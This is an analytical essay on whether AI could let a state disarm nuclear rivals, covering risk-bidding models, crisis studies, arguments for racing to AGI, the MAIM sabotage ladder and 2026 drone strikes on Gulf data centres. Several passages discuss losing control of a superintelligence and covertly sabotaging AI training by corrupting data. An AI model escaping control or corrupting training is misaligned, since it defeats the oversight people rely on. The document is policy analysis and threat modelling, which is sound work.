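In the Taiwan example, the United States would defend the island with conventional forces and would not need to issue an ultimatum. China would then have to decide whether to start a nuclear exchange with weapons that might not survive the first hour. This is easier to believe than a demand backed by a threat to strike first, because the leading state only has to ignore its rival's nuclear threats.

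### Bidding in risk

In Fearon's comparison of nuclear crises to auctions, each side bids by accepting some risk of nuclear war. Suppose a state gains V if its opponent backs down, loses C if nuclear war breaks out, and gets nothing if it concedes. Standing firm is better than conceding as long as the risk of war is below:

V / (V + C)

If the leading state values the issue at 1 and would lose 100 in a nuclear war, it should accept a risk of war of up to 1 per cent. A rival that would also lose 100 but values the issue at 5 should accept nearly 5 per cent, so it can raise the risk beyond what the leader should accept.

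The leader can raise its own limit by reducing what it would lose. The table keeps the leader's stake at 1.

| Leader's loss in a nuclear war | Highest risk it should accept |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 0 | any risk |

To match a rival that values the issue at 5, the leader would have to cut its expected losses by 80 per cent. If a rival fighting for its survival valued the issue at 50, it might accept a 33 per cent risk, and the leader would have to cut them by 98 per cent. If the rival could do no damage at all, it could not use risk to put pressure on the leader, and relative strength would again decide the outcome.

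North Korea fits the auction well. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon suggests that Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than any other government cares about removing him. But the example assumes that enough North Korean weapons would survive a first strike. It shows that wealth and thousands of extra warheads aren't enough to coerce a weaker state that can still retaliate. It doesn't refute those who believe in an AI-enabled disarming strike, because they deny that enough weapons would survive.

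North Korea's earlier history is a bigger problem for the view that the threat of a disarming strike would be enough to coerce. The threat to Seoul helped to deter an American attack in 1994, before North Korea had a nuclear arsenal, and Fearon notes that the city is still dangerously exposed to a conventional missile barrage. A state without usable nuclear weapons can therefore still have a threat to bargain with, and Russia and China have many more conventional missiles than North Korea does.

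### Two studies that disagree

In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies of this question with nearly opposite conclusions. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. His explanation, which fits the auction, is that a state with more warheads can destroy more of its enemy's, so it expects to lose less in a war and will run greater risks. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book, uses data on 52 pairings of states in crises and reports that states with larger arsenals are over ten times more likely than those with smaller ones to achieve their basic goals.

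Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann concluded, in Duck of Minerva's summary, that nuclear weapons don't add credibility to compellent threats, which demand that a target do something rather than refrain from it. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, cite Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book as finding that states with a nuclear monopoly over their target succeeded in 16 per cent of their attempts at coercion, compared with 33 per cent for states without nuclear weapons.

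Both findings can be true, because Kroenig compared nuclear-armed states with each other, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compared nuclear-armed states with states that had no nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann's result is more relevant here, because a target without nuclear weapons is in much the same position as a rival whose weapons the leader could destroy at will. Such targets usually refused the demands made of them.

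*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) suggests that nuclear threats are hard to believe both because the state making them fears retaliation and because there is a taboo against using nuclear weapons at all. A nuclear monopoly removes only the fear of retaliation. A state that leads in AI and could disarm its rival with conventional weapons might avoid both problems.

Neither study includes many nuclear cases. If the 16 per cent came from eight successes in 50 threats, for example, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 29 per cent. Chance alone probably wouldn't explain the gap, but nuclear powers may make open threats mainly in disputes where quieter pressure has already failed. Neither dataset includes cases in which a government gave way before a crisis started, and those are the cases in which primacy would have worked best.

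Kroenig's result could depend on how he classified a handful of crises. If superior states had won ten times out of 26 and inferior states once, the ratio would be ten to one. Reclassifying one of those ten wins as a win for the inferior side would cut the ratio to nine to two, or 4.5 to one. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, point out that studies have found no effect, a limited effect and a substantial one. They expect results to change with the choice of cases and coding, because they think different nuclear crises follow different logics.

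The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how hard it can be to code who won a crisis. The United States had a far larger arsenal, and the Soviet Union publicly withdrew its missiles from Cuba. But Kennedy also agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, a deal he kept secret even from his vice president. On the first day of the crisis, he had asked what difference the missiles in Cuba made, since the Soviets already had "enough to blow us up now anyway". Preble and Ruiz take this as evidence that superiority was irrelevant to him. The remark is less useful as evidence about Khrushchev, though, and the argument for leverage is about how the weaker side behaves.

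In *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev revisit Kroenig's question and reach the different answer given in their title. If survivability matters more than superiority, past crises between states that could both retaliate are a poor guide to a crisis in which only one can. Neither study's dataset includes a crisis in which both sides knew that one could disarm the other.

### Ten years of announced primacy

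The closest example of such a case may be the decade after Lieber and Press published their 2006 article. They wrote that the United States could already disarm China and would probably be able to for another ten years or more. China had 18 intercontinental missiles in fixed positions. It stored the warheads separately and needed about two hours to fuel the missiles, so Lieber and Press thought a strike could succeed even if China was on alert. They also wrote that Russia's leaders could no longer count on a survivable deterrent. In 2016, Lieber and Press said that almost everything they had learned since 2006 suggested they had understated the improvement in American capabilities.

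If Lieber and Press were right, the United States had nuclear primacy over Russia and China for years, and their argument had appeared in a leading foreign policy journal. Neither rival became noticeably more compliant. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea in 2014, and China built artificial islands in disputed waters. Primacy may have made China more cautious about Taiwan, as Lieber and Press suggested it would, but China also had other reasons not to attack.

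This is a weak test, because the American government never claimed primacy or made demands based on it. Russia and China may not have believed it existed. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a reply to the article, called primacy "a notoriously poorly defined and elusive goal". People who expect AI to undermine nuclear deterrence would say that a much larger advantage would be harder to doubt, but the leading state would still have to make its rival aware of it.

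### Proving it without losing it

A state can't use a capability to coerce a rival that doesn't know about it, but revealing the capability gives the rival a reason to adapt. Green and Long named this dilemma in the title of their article *Conceal or Reveal?* For example, while the Soviet navy didn't know how often the Americans were following its submarines, the tracking gave Moscow no reason to make concessions.

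Suppose an AI system finds a way to locate submarines by combining satellite radar with recordings from underwater microphones. The leading state tells its rival that the rival's submarines are no longer safe. The rival has heard such claims before, so the leading state gives it a list of where ten of those submarines were last month.

The rival can check this list better than the leader can, because it knows where its submarines were. If nine positions are right and one is wrong, it learns which submarine escaped detection and can look for what that crew did differently. A perfect list would be more frightening, but the rival might conclude that the leader had a spy at naval headquarters or had broken into its computers. It would then change its codes and arrest people, but still trust its submarines.

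The rival could also experiment by sending submarines out at different depths and speeds and watching how the leader's ships and aircraft reacted. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy mentioned a cheap decoy, playing recordings of a submarine through a powerful underwater speaker. Fearon passes on a stranger idea from his colleague Andrew Lim. If the oceans became transparent, Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal, China in Lake Qinghai and the United States in Lake Superior, where enemy ships couldn't follow them.

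The leader would lose least by revealing a method that its rival couldn't quickly counter, such as one that worked against submarines at any depth and speed. A method that relied on crews' habits might stop working within weeks once revealed. The leader would then have leverage only until the rival adapted, so it would have to obtain concessions before then that the rival couldn't take back.

Vague hints would give away less. The leader could let its rival suspect that something was wrong, and the rival might become more careful without knowing what to fix. But Lieber and Press report that Russian military leaders publicly doubted as early as 1998 whether their submarines could evade American detection, and those doubts didn't make Russia submit. Governments usually respond to such worries by spending money. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* summarizes recent studies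 that find states have constantly tried to cancel out their rivals' nuclear advantages. This suggests that governments take the leverage seriously and that it rarely lasts.

### What the rival would have to give up

A threat to disarm a rival works only if the rival believes that the leader would rather strike than accept a refusal. Preble and Ruiz argue that a threat of nuclear war is hard to believe when anything less than survival is at stake. Nobody would expect a president to risk a failed strike over a trade dispute. A rival might believe the threat if the president feared for his country's future, but he would then probably demand something drastic, such as closing an AI programme or handing over warheads. The rival would be least willing to accept demands like these.

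The rival also has to expect that complying will end the demands. Preble and Ruiz quote Schelling's point that a threat of massive destruction needs an implied promise not to carry it out if the enemy complies. A state with a growing AI lead would find that promise hard to make. If China gave up its submarines this year, it would be even weaker when the next demand came. China could lift a blockade of Taiwan and still defend itself later, because its government and weapons would remain in place, but accepting foreign control would not leave it that protection.

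Preble and Ruiz cite research by Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin on crises between very unequal nuclear powers, which found that a large numerical advantage did not help the stronger side, or even hurt it, because weaker states show more resolve when their survival is at stake. A government that expected to be destroyed or ruled by foreigners whatever it did would have little reason to hold back its weapons. It could use one or two against a military base and dare the leader to continue, or launch them all before losing them.

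An ultimatum also gives up surprise. China, for example, could use the time before a deadline to mount and disperse its stored warheads, which would make it much harder to disarm. Primacy that depends on catching a rival unprepared is therefore much less useful for coercion than for an attack.

The rival could also make its own threats more believable by automating them. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British members of parliament and the general public about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it. A state that feared a disarming strike could announce that its computers would launch its missiles at the first sign of an attack. The leading state would then have to take the threat seriously even if it thought the rival's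 leaders would lose their nerve. But a false alarm could then start the war.

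## The disarmament premise in arguments for racing to AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, issued 32 recommendations. The first, MeriTalk reported, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with help from the Pentagon.

Racing to AGI is worthwhile only if the winner gets something that the runner-up can't get a year later. The strongest case for racing is that the first state to build superintelligence would dominate all the others, so the United States can't let China get there first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify two conditions for such dominance. Military capability must advance suddenly, because gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. Superintelligence must also destroy a nuclear-armed rival's ability to threaten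 retaliation. Without the second condition, the winner would have only what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance.

Advocates of racing have said little about how the winner would use superintelligence to achieve dominance. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list the challenges for an American project, including staying ahead, avoiding war, keeping control of the AI and turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage. For the last step, they can offer only open questions, such as whether destroying a rival's nuclear and AI arsenals would be enough. They oppose such a project, but suggest that aiming for one specific strategic capability might be safer than building superintelligence and then looking for a way to use it. A specific aim would also give critics a definite plan to examine.

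### Coming second if deterrence holds

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race won't rule the world. The loser could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but would have more trouble protecting its interests elsewhere, because a threat of nuclear war over a minor stake is hard to believe. The side with better conventional forces would therefore usually win proxy wars. Goldstein and Salib doubt, for example, that a United States that had lost the race could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

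Fearon reaches a similar conclusion in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. If countries remain vulnerable to nuclear attack, he doesn't see how getting AGI first could bring a large enough military advantage to justify panic or very dangerous policies. He accepts that the first state to exploit AGI in battle might seize marginal territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. Better targeting could also help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AGI would favour defenders once several states had it, because attackers must cross ground under increasingly accurate fire.

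Coming second in a race to AGI would be more tolerable for the United States than for Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons and might lose its self-government. Japan and South Korea would also have to question whether they could still rely on American promises. An American government that cares about its allies therefore has a reason to compete even if deterrence holds. That concern justifies building better conventional forces, but it is a weak reason to accept a substantial risk of nuclear war or of losing control of AI.

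### Coming second if deterrence fails

If AGI does threaten deterrence, Goldstein and Salib expect grave danger whoever wins the race. For instance, a weaker state might get around missile defence by hiding a nuclear stockpile in a remote place and threatening to detonate it there, hoping to cause a nuclear winter.

This half of their argument has a gap, because a world can be dangerous for everyone and still be much worse for the loser. Goldstein and Salib themselves write that a state with the only usable nuclear weapons might demand tribute or annex large parts of the globe. Someone who favours racing could agree with all of this and conclude that the United States should try to win.

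Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the assumption of those who favor racing that superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else. On that assumption, they argue, a race to build it is likely to end badly even for the leader.

A rival that expects to be disarmed has a reason to attack before the project succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways such an attack might be avoided. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it has no reason to race, and the leader has less reason to hurry. The leader might hide its progress, but data centres and their power supplies are hard to conceal. Or the rival might hold off because it thinks it can win, but that requires a close race, which leaves no time for safety. The first case gives the leader more reason to hurry than they suggest, since it might want to finish before the rival understands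 the threat.

The leader could also lose control of the AI it builds. An AI able to defeat the armed forces of nuclear powers could defeat its owner's forces too, so the assumption that makes winning so valuable also makes losing control much worse. Katzke and Futerman add that only extremely fast progress would create such an advantage, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. This part of their argument shows that the assumption raises the risk, but they take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

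Even if a superintelligence stayed under control, the company, project leader or security agency in charge of it would have the same advantage over the rest of the country that the state had over its rivals, which would make a coup easier. An American victory in the race might therefore destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three dangers of racing: the United States could lose, the race could cause a war, and humans could lose control of AI. The danger of war remains even if fears of a disarming strike are unjustified.

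Rendall and colleagues also answer Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down when necessary to make AI safe. They reply that the United States would first have to gain that lead without provoking a war, and then either frighten China into accepting its safety rules or disarm China and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore also depends on the disarmament premise. It also assumes that the government would want to use its lead for safety, but they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended.

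### When racing would be the better choice

The table sets out what follows from racing or holding back in each case.

| | The state races | The state holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterrence holds** | It may gain wealth and conventional strength. It also takes risks with safety and alarms its rivals, for a prize that doesn't include dominance over them. | A rival may get AGI first and win regional conflicts, but the state can still deter an invasion of its own territory. |
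| **Deterrence fails** | It may win and dominate. It may also lose the race, suffer an attack before it finishes, or lose control of its AI. | A rival that races may disarm and dominate it. If rivals hold back too, nobody is disarmed. |

Some invented numbers show how the choice depends on the probabilities. Let a catastrophe, meaning a nuclear war or a permanent loss of control over AI, cost 100. Suppose racing cuts the chance that a rival gets superintelligence first from 50 to 20 per cent. If deterrence holds, suppose that the dangers of racing slightly outweigh its economic and military benefits, for a net cost of 1. Racing is then the better choice when:

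f × (0.3 × D − 100 × r) > (1 − f) × 1

Here f is the chance that deterrence fails, D is the harm of being dominated by a rival, and r is how much racing adds to the chance of catastrophe if deterrence fails. The table shows how large f must be to justify racing.

| Added chance of catastrophe | If domination is as bad as catastrophe | If domination is half as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4% | 9% |
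| 10 points | 5% | 17% |
| 20 points | 9% | racing is never better |
| 28 points | 33% | racing is never better |
| 35 points | racing is never better | racing is never better |

The first two rows support the case for racing, because when racing adds little danger, even a small suspicion that deterrence will fail is enough to justify it. The bottom row illustrates Katzke and Futerman's argument that when racing is dangerous enough, even certainty that deterrence will fail doesn't justify it. For someone who thinks domination is half as bad as nuclear war, that happens at a much lower level of danger.

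Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state would race. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and is 90 per cent confident that it can control it. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will accept a 10 per cent chance of disaster to avoid a 20 per cent chance. But if going ahead also carried a 15 per cent chance of a ruinous war, the total risk would be about 24 per cent, and holding back would be better.

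### Whether China is racing

The benefit of racing also depends on what the rival would otherwise do. In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall and colleagues find that China isn't obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-associated actors have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. American policy has been inconsistent, since the government has allowed Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

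Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme. But if Rendall and colleagues are right, Americans who favour racing overestimate what the United States would gain from it. If China had only a 10 per cent chance of getting superintelligence first while the United States held back, racing could cut that chance by at most 10 percentage points, and might increase it by persuading China to race too.

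Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other has more than a one in nine chance of doing so. They conclude that inspections to verify an agreement could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

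That conclusion depends on how bad it is to hold back alone. If the state that held back would be disarmed and dominated, a payoff of 0 seems too high. With a payoff of −20, a state would have to be more than 72 per cent confident in its rival's restraint to hold back itself. The conclusion also depends on the value of winning. A government that would rather dominate than live with an equal, and valued racing alone at 12, would race whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman rule this out by assuming that states care mainly about survival and that racing is very dangerous even for the winner.

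The disarmament premise therefore makes an agreement more valuable but harder to trust. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from most civilian AI, because with present methods it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They accept that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make such a project harder to identify.

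### What the racers can reply

Advocates of racing can argue that even a small chance of being disarmed outweighs almost everything else. With the invented numbers, a 4 or 5 per cent chance can be enough to justify racing. But a government that races because of a 5 per cent chance that deterrence fails can't dismiss a 5 per cent chance of losing control of AI as speculation. Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because nobody can yet conceive of it. They point out that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. The same is true of unknown ways to disarm a nuclear power, so their objection also supports the argument for racing.

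A more modest reply is that a state could use an AI lead to protect its own deterrent. Better AI might find weaknesses in its command network before an enemy did, or design better decoys for its missile launchers. Fearon accepts that time lags could matter and that a defender would benefit from having the same AGI capabilities as the attacker. This is a good reason not to fall far behind but a weaker reason to be first, because many countermeasures need no advanced AI, can be started now, and would be useful even if the state lost the race. A rival might also not believe that a crash programme to build superintelligence was purely defensive.

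Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, makes a different case for speed in her volume with colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union. Faster development would shorten this period. AGI could then help governments simulate a crisis and see how an adversary might interpret a blockade or a troop movement.

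Kreps's argument applies to development that rivals can observe. She assumes that governments and companies will reveal enough about test results and computing power for others to follow their progress, and she wants states to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon. A programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would probably hide its progress and treat AGI as such a weapon. Kreps concedes that an open state could be at a disadvantage against a secretive rival.

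In the same volume, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that competition makes AI development less safe. He notes that companies that once held back models for months now often report only days or weeks of external testing, though he attributes some of this to better safety processes. He adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had policies allowing them to relax safeguards if competitors did so. If he is right, a faster race would reduce the openness that Kreps's argument requires.

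The disarmament premise creates another problem for Kreps's argument. If deterrence is going to hold, seeing a rival's progress may calm a government that had imagined something worse. But if the rival is close to being able to disarm it, seeing this would give the government a better reason to panic.

### Reasons to compete without the premise

Many reasons to compete in AI don't depend on disarming anyone. The US-China Commission argued in its 2025 report, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI will control the encryption of the digital economy and enable breakthroughs in materials, energy and medicine. It is hard to tell whether the Commission still wants a crash programme for AGI, because its 2025 recommendation on the race in AI and other advanced technologies is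 in a classified annex, according to Lokmat Times' *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. When the Commission published *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack* in June 2026, its chair, Randy Schriver, said that competition with China over AI had real stakes for American security and the economy.

These reasons support a programme focused on using AI in industry rather than on reaching AGI first. The U.S.-China Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that China could gain an advantage by using AI throughout its factories and collecting the data they produce, even if American controls limited its computing power for training new models. Reaching AGI first wouldn't by itself put AI into American factories. Fearon similarly thinks the most important military effects may come from using AGI to make a country's defence industry far more efficient, which depends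 on political and organisational skill as well as technology.

Katzke and Futerman wrote in 2024 that the dominant view in American politics favoured keeping a general technological lead over China, and they argue that the country can do this without racing to superintelligence. A government can subsidise chip factories, buy better drones and encourage hospitals to use AI while still agreeing with China to limit the largest training projects. If those projects were safe, limiting them would mean giving up some economic growth. But the government could resume them later, and being second in the meantime would harm the country far less than a nuclear war.

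## Fear of disarmament as a motive for attacking AGI projects

A country that expects a rival's AI to disarm it in a few years may attack the rival while it still can. Both countries would be better off if the rival promised never to exploit its advantage and kept the promise. But nothing would force the rival to keep its promise once it was strong enough to break it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, one of the standard explanations for preventive war.

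Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning it all and would lose 20 in the fighting, so each can expect 30 from a war. Any peaceful division that gives both more than 30 is better for both. Then one state learns that the other will soon have superintelligence and would be certain to win a later war. The rising state can offer the weaker one a permanent share of 40, but once the superintelligence exists, the weaker state could gain nothing by fighting and would have to accept 5, or even nothing. If the weaker state expects this, it does better to fight now.

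A nuclear deterrent solves much of this problem, because a state that can still retaliate after falling behind doesn't need to trust its rival's promises. Falling behind in AI is therefore much more frightening to a government that also expects to lose its deterrent.

### Why a false belief is enough

Karl Mueller, a researcher at RAND, argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that stability depends less on the real pace and effects of AGI than on what leaders believe about them. A government that wrongly thinks its submarines are about to become detectable has the same motive to attack an AGI project as one that is right.

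Burdette and Demelash ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees in their research an awkward choice between telling policymakers how powerful AI could become, which might make war more likely, and leaving them uninformed in the hope that the technology turns out to be stabilising.

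Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. He admits that this is difficult for the US government, because AI companies get more attention than it does and exaggerate to attract investment. Chinese officials could therefore base their view of the American threat partly on those exaggerations.

Many governments might not fear disarmament enough to attack an AGI project. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as nobody has seen it. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. A government with that plan would have little reason to destroy American laboratories and would want spies inside them.

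### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of attack can be stabilizing. In their view, a rival's bid for superintelligence endangers other states because the rival may use the AI to dominate them, or may lose control of it and put everyone at risk. Other states will therefore sabotage the project before it finishes, and a government that expects this won't make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

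They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spying on a project's staff, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres, their cooling systems or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical strikes on data centres or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

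Hendrycks and colleagues think cyberattacks would probably make physical strikes unnecessary. They also think defence is impractical, because nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long and still leave it open to spies and hackers. They claim MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, but want governments to stabilise it by agreeing on which actions count as escalation, building data centres far from cities and accepting inspections.

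### What sabotage could and couldn't stop

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to be easy, because a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would expose most AI companies. But reading a company's messages may not reveal whether its next model will break nuclear deterrence, since the company's own researchers may not know.

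Many warnings that a rival was close to a decisive breakthrough would be false if such cases were rare. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is that close. Suppose also that a spy agency would raise the alarm in 80 per cent of cases where the rival was close, and in 10 per cent of cases where it was not. An alarm would then be right only about 30 per cent of the time. Inspections could improve these odds, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could check a project without revealing its secrets. But inspections require the rival's cooperation, which is hardest to get when suspicion is greatest.

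Mazarr also sees no obvious threshold for an attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. With a clear escalation ladder, a rival knows what will happen if it crosses a line, but not where the line is. If one government draws the line at AI that does most AI research and its rival draws it at AI that designs weapons, the rival may think it is safe while the first government is preparing to attack.

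The number of targets is another difficulty. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that delay would be enough. If an attack destroyed 80 per cent of a country's AI chips, a six-month training run would take two and a half years on the remaining chips, provided the surviving sites could work together. An attack would be less effective after training had finished, because the owner could copy the model's files to many places. Bombing the data centre where the model was trained wouldn't remove those copies, though the owner would still need chips to run them.

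Covert sabotage is the easiest kind to carry out but the least useful for deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often fail on their own, which gives saboteurs cover. A company that blames a failed run on bad luck will start another. To deter it, the saboteur would have to reveal what it had done, and the company could then find the flaw and fix it.

Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. During the Cold War, a government with a secure second strike could safely wait when it received an ambiguous warning, because it could still retaliate if the warning was true. Under MAIM, a government that waits may lose its last chance to act, so Mazarr warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

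### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

In 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iranian drones attacked Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Fox LA's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers expose cloud industry’s vulnerability* reports that Amazon confirmed drones had directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged one in Bahrain. The strikes cut power and damaged the buildings, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

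Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported that one of the damaged sites in the UAE and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later. A second Bahraini site was damaged in April, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

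Iran has also made explicit threats. In late March the Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies as potential targets, including American technology firms and the Emirati AI company G42. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament told governments and investors in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that he accused of aiding attacks on Iran.

These attacks support Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that cheap weapons can disable a data centre for months, but they are poor evidence that threats of sabotage stop AI projects. EnterpriseAM reports that work has generally continued on more than $100 billion of AI construction in the Gulf, although the UAE is considering spreading its planned 5-gigawatt campus across the country. Hindustan Times reports that Emirati officials have also discussed putting data centres underground.

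Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun and wasn't trying to stop anyone from reaching AGI. It also hit sites in two countries without nuclear weapons. The United States didn't respond with a nuclear attack when American companies lost property there, but that is weak evidence of how it would respond to missiles landing in Virginia.

### Discouraging an attack

Mueller thinks a race to AGI will lead to war only if AI gives a leader a reason to attack and deterrence then fails. Much writing about AI considers only the motive, although governments often have reasons to attack one another and rarely do. His general view is clear from the title of a 2025 article he wrote with three RAND colleagues, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

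He sets out three ways to discourage an attack on an AI project. A state can make the attack likely to fail by hiding its facilities, defending them or building spares. It can threaten retaliation. Or it can make peace more attractive, for instance by sharing technology or showing that it doesn't plan to exploit its lead.

The threat of retaliation is most credible against a large attack. Crippling the American AI industry would take far more than a few small strikes, and any government planning to do it would have to consider the US nuclear arsenal. Threatening nuclear retaliation is much less convincing as a response to corrupting a data set or murdering a researcher, especially if the victim can't prove who was responsible. Threatening the attacker's own AI industry might not deter it either. Mueller notes that a state losing the race could gladly sacrifice its weaker project to destroy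 the leader's stronger one.

These approaches can also work against each other. Heavy defences make a project harder to attack but more threatening to rivals, who would be reassured by an exposed project but might be tempted to attack it. Mueller favours measures that avoid this trade-off, such as spare capacity and better ways to trace cyberattacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) would make resilience the centre of American policy, whatever course the race takes. Mazarr similarly wants the United States and China to pledge not to attack each other's AI projects and to back the pledge with resilience, which would give each country less reason to fear that the other will break it.

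### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a state that reacts to the same fear by rushing to deploy its own AGI. The first state to deploy incurs a cost I. With probability π its AGI is safe, and that state gains a prize V while the other gets nothing. If the AGI is unsafe, both states each lose C in a catastrophe.

The catastrophe is equally bad for both, so it makes no difference when a state compares being first with being second. Being first is better whenever πV is greater than I. But deploying is worth doing for its own sake only if πV also exceeds the expected loss from catastrophe. Between these two points lies what Tan calls the suicide region:

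I < πV < I + (1 − π)C

If π is 60 per cent, V is 100, I is 10 and C is 200, the first state expects to lose 30 and the second 80. Each would rather be first, even though both would be better off if nobody deployed. Doubling C, the severity of the catastrophe, to 400 raises the expected losses to 110 and 160, but being first is still better by 50.

The result depends on each state assuming that if it doesn't deploy, the other will. If both would wait, neither loses anything by waiting. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race starts and can settle on mutual restraint if they fear catastrophe enough.

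Tan also assumes that the loser has no second strike. If nuclear deterrence survived, the prize, V, would be smaller. Suppose V fell from 100 to 20 and the second state kept 30 per cent of it. The first state would then expect to lose about 82 and the second about 76, so each would prefer to wait. The model shows that believing second place means subjugation is dangerous, but it is not evidence that the belief is true.

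One of Tan's remedies is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the original example, a share above about 42 per cent would remove the incentive to go first. The guarantee faces the commitment problem again, because a winner that could disarm the loser would not need to hand over the share.

The model also leaves out the option of attacking. In the same example, suppose an attack brings a loss of 10 and has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the rival, after which neither state deploys. The attacker's expected loss is 26, slightly less than the 30 from deploying first. A 2 per cent chance of provoking a nuclear war with a loss of 200 would cancel that advantage.

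### Fearing disarmament but not retaliation

An attack on an American or Chinese AI project would differ from past strikes on nuclear programmes because the victim already has nuclear weapons. The attacker must believe that its own deterrent will fail later, and also that the victim won't retaliate with nuclear weapons now. Attacking makes sense when:

g × f × a × D > r × N

Here g is the chance that the rival gets superintelligence if left alone, f is the chance that that superintelligence breaks deterrence, and a is the share of the danger that the attack removes. D is the harm of being dominated, r is the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, and N is the harm of that war. The table assumes that g is 50 per cent, a is 30 per cent, and domination is as bad as nuclear war.

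| Chance that superintelligence breaks deterrence | Highest acceptable chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 6% |
| 80% | 12% |

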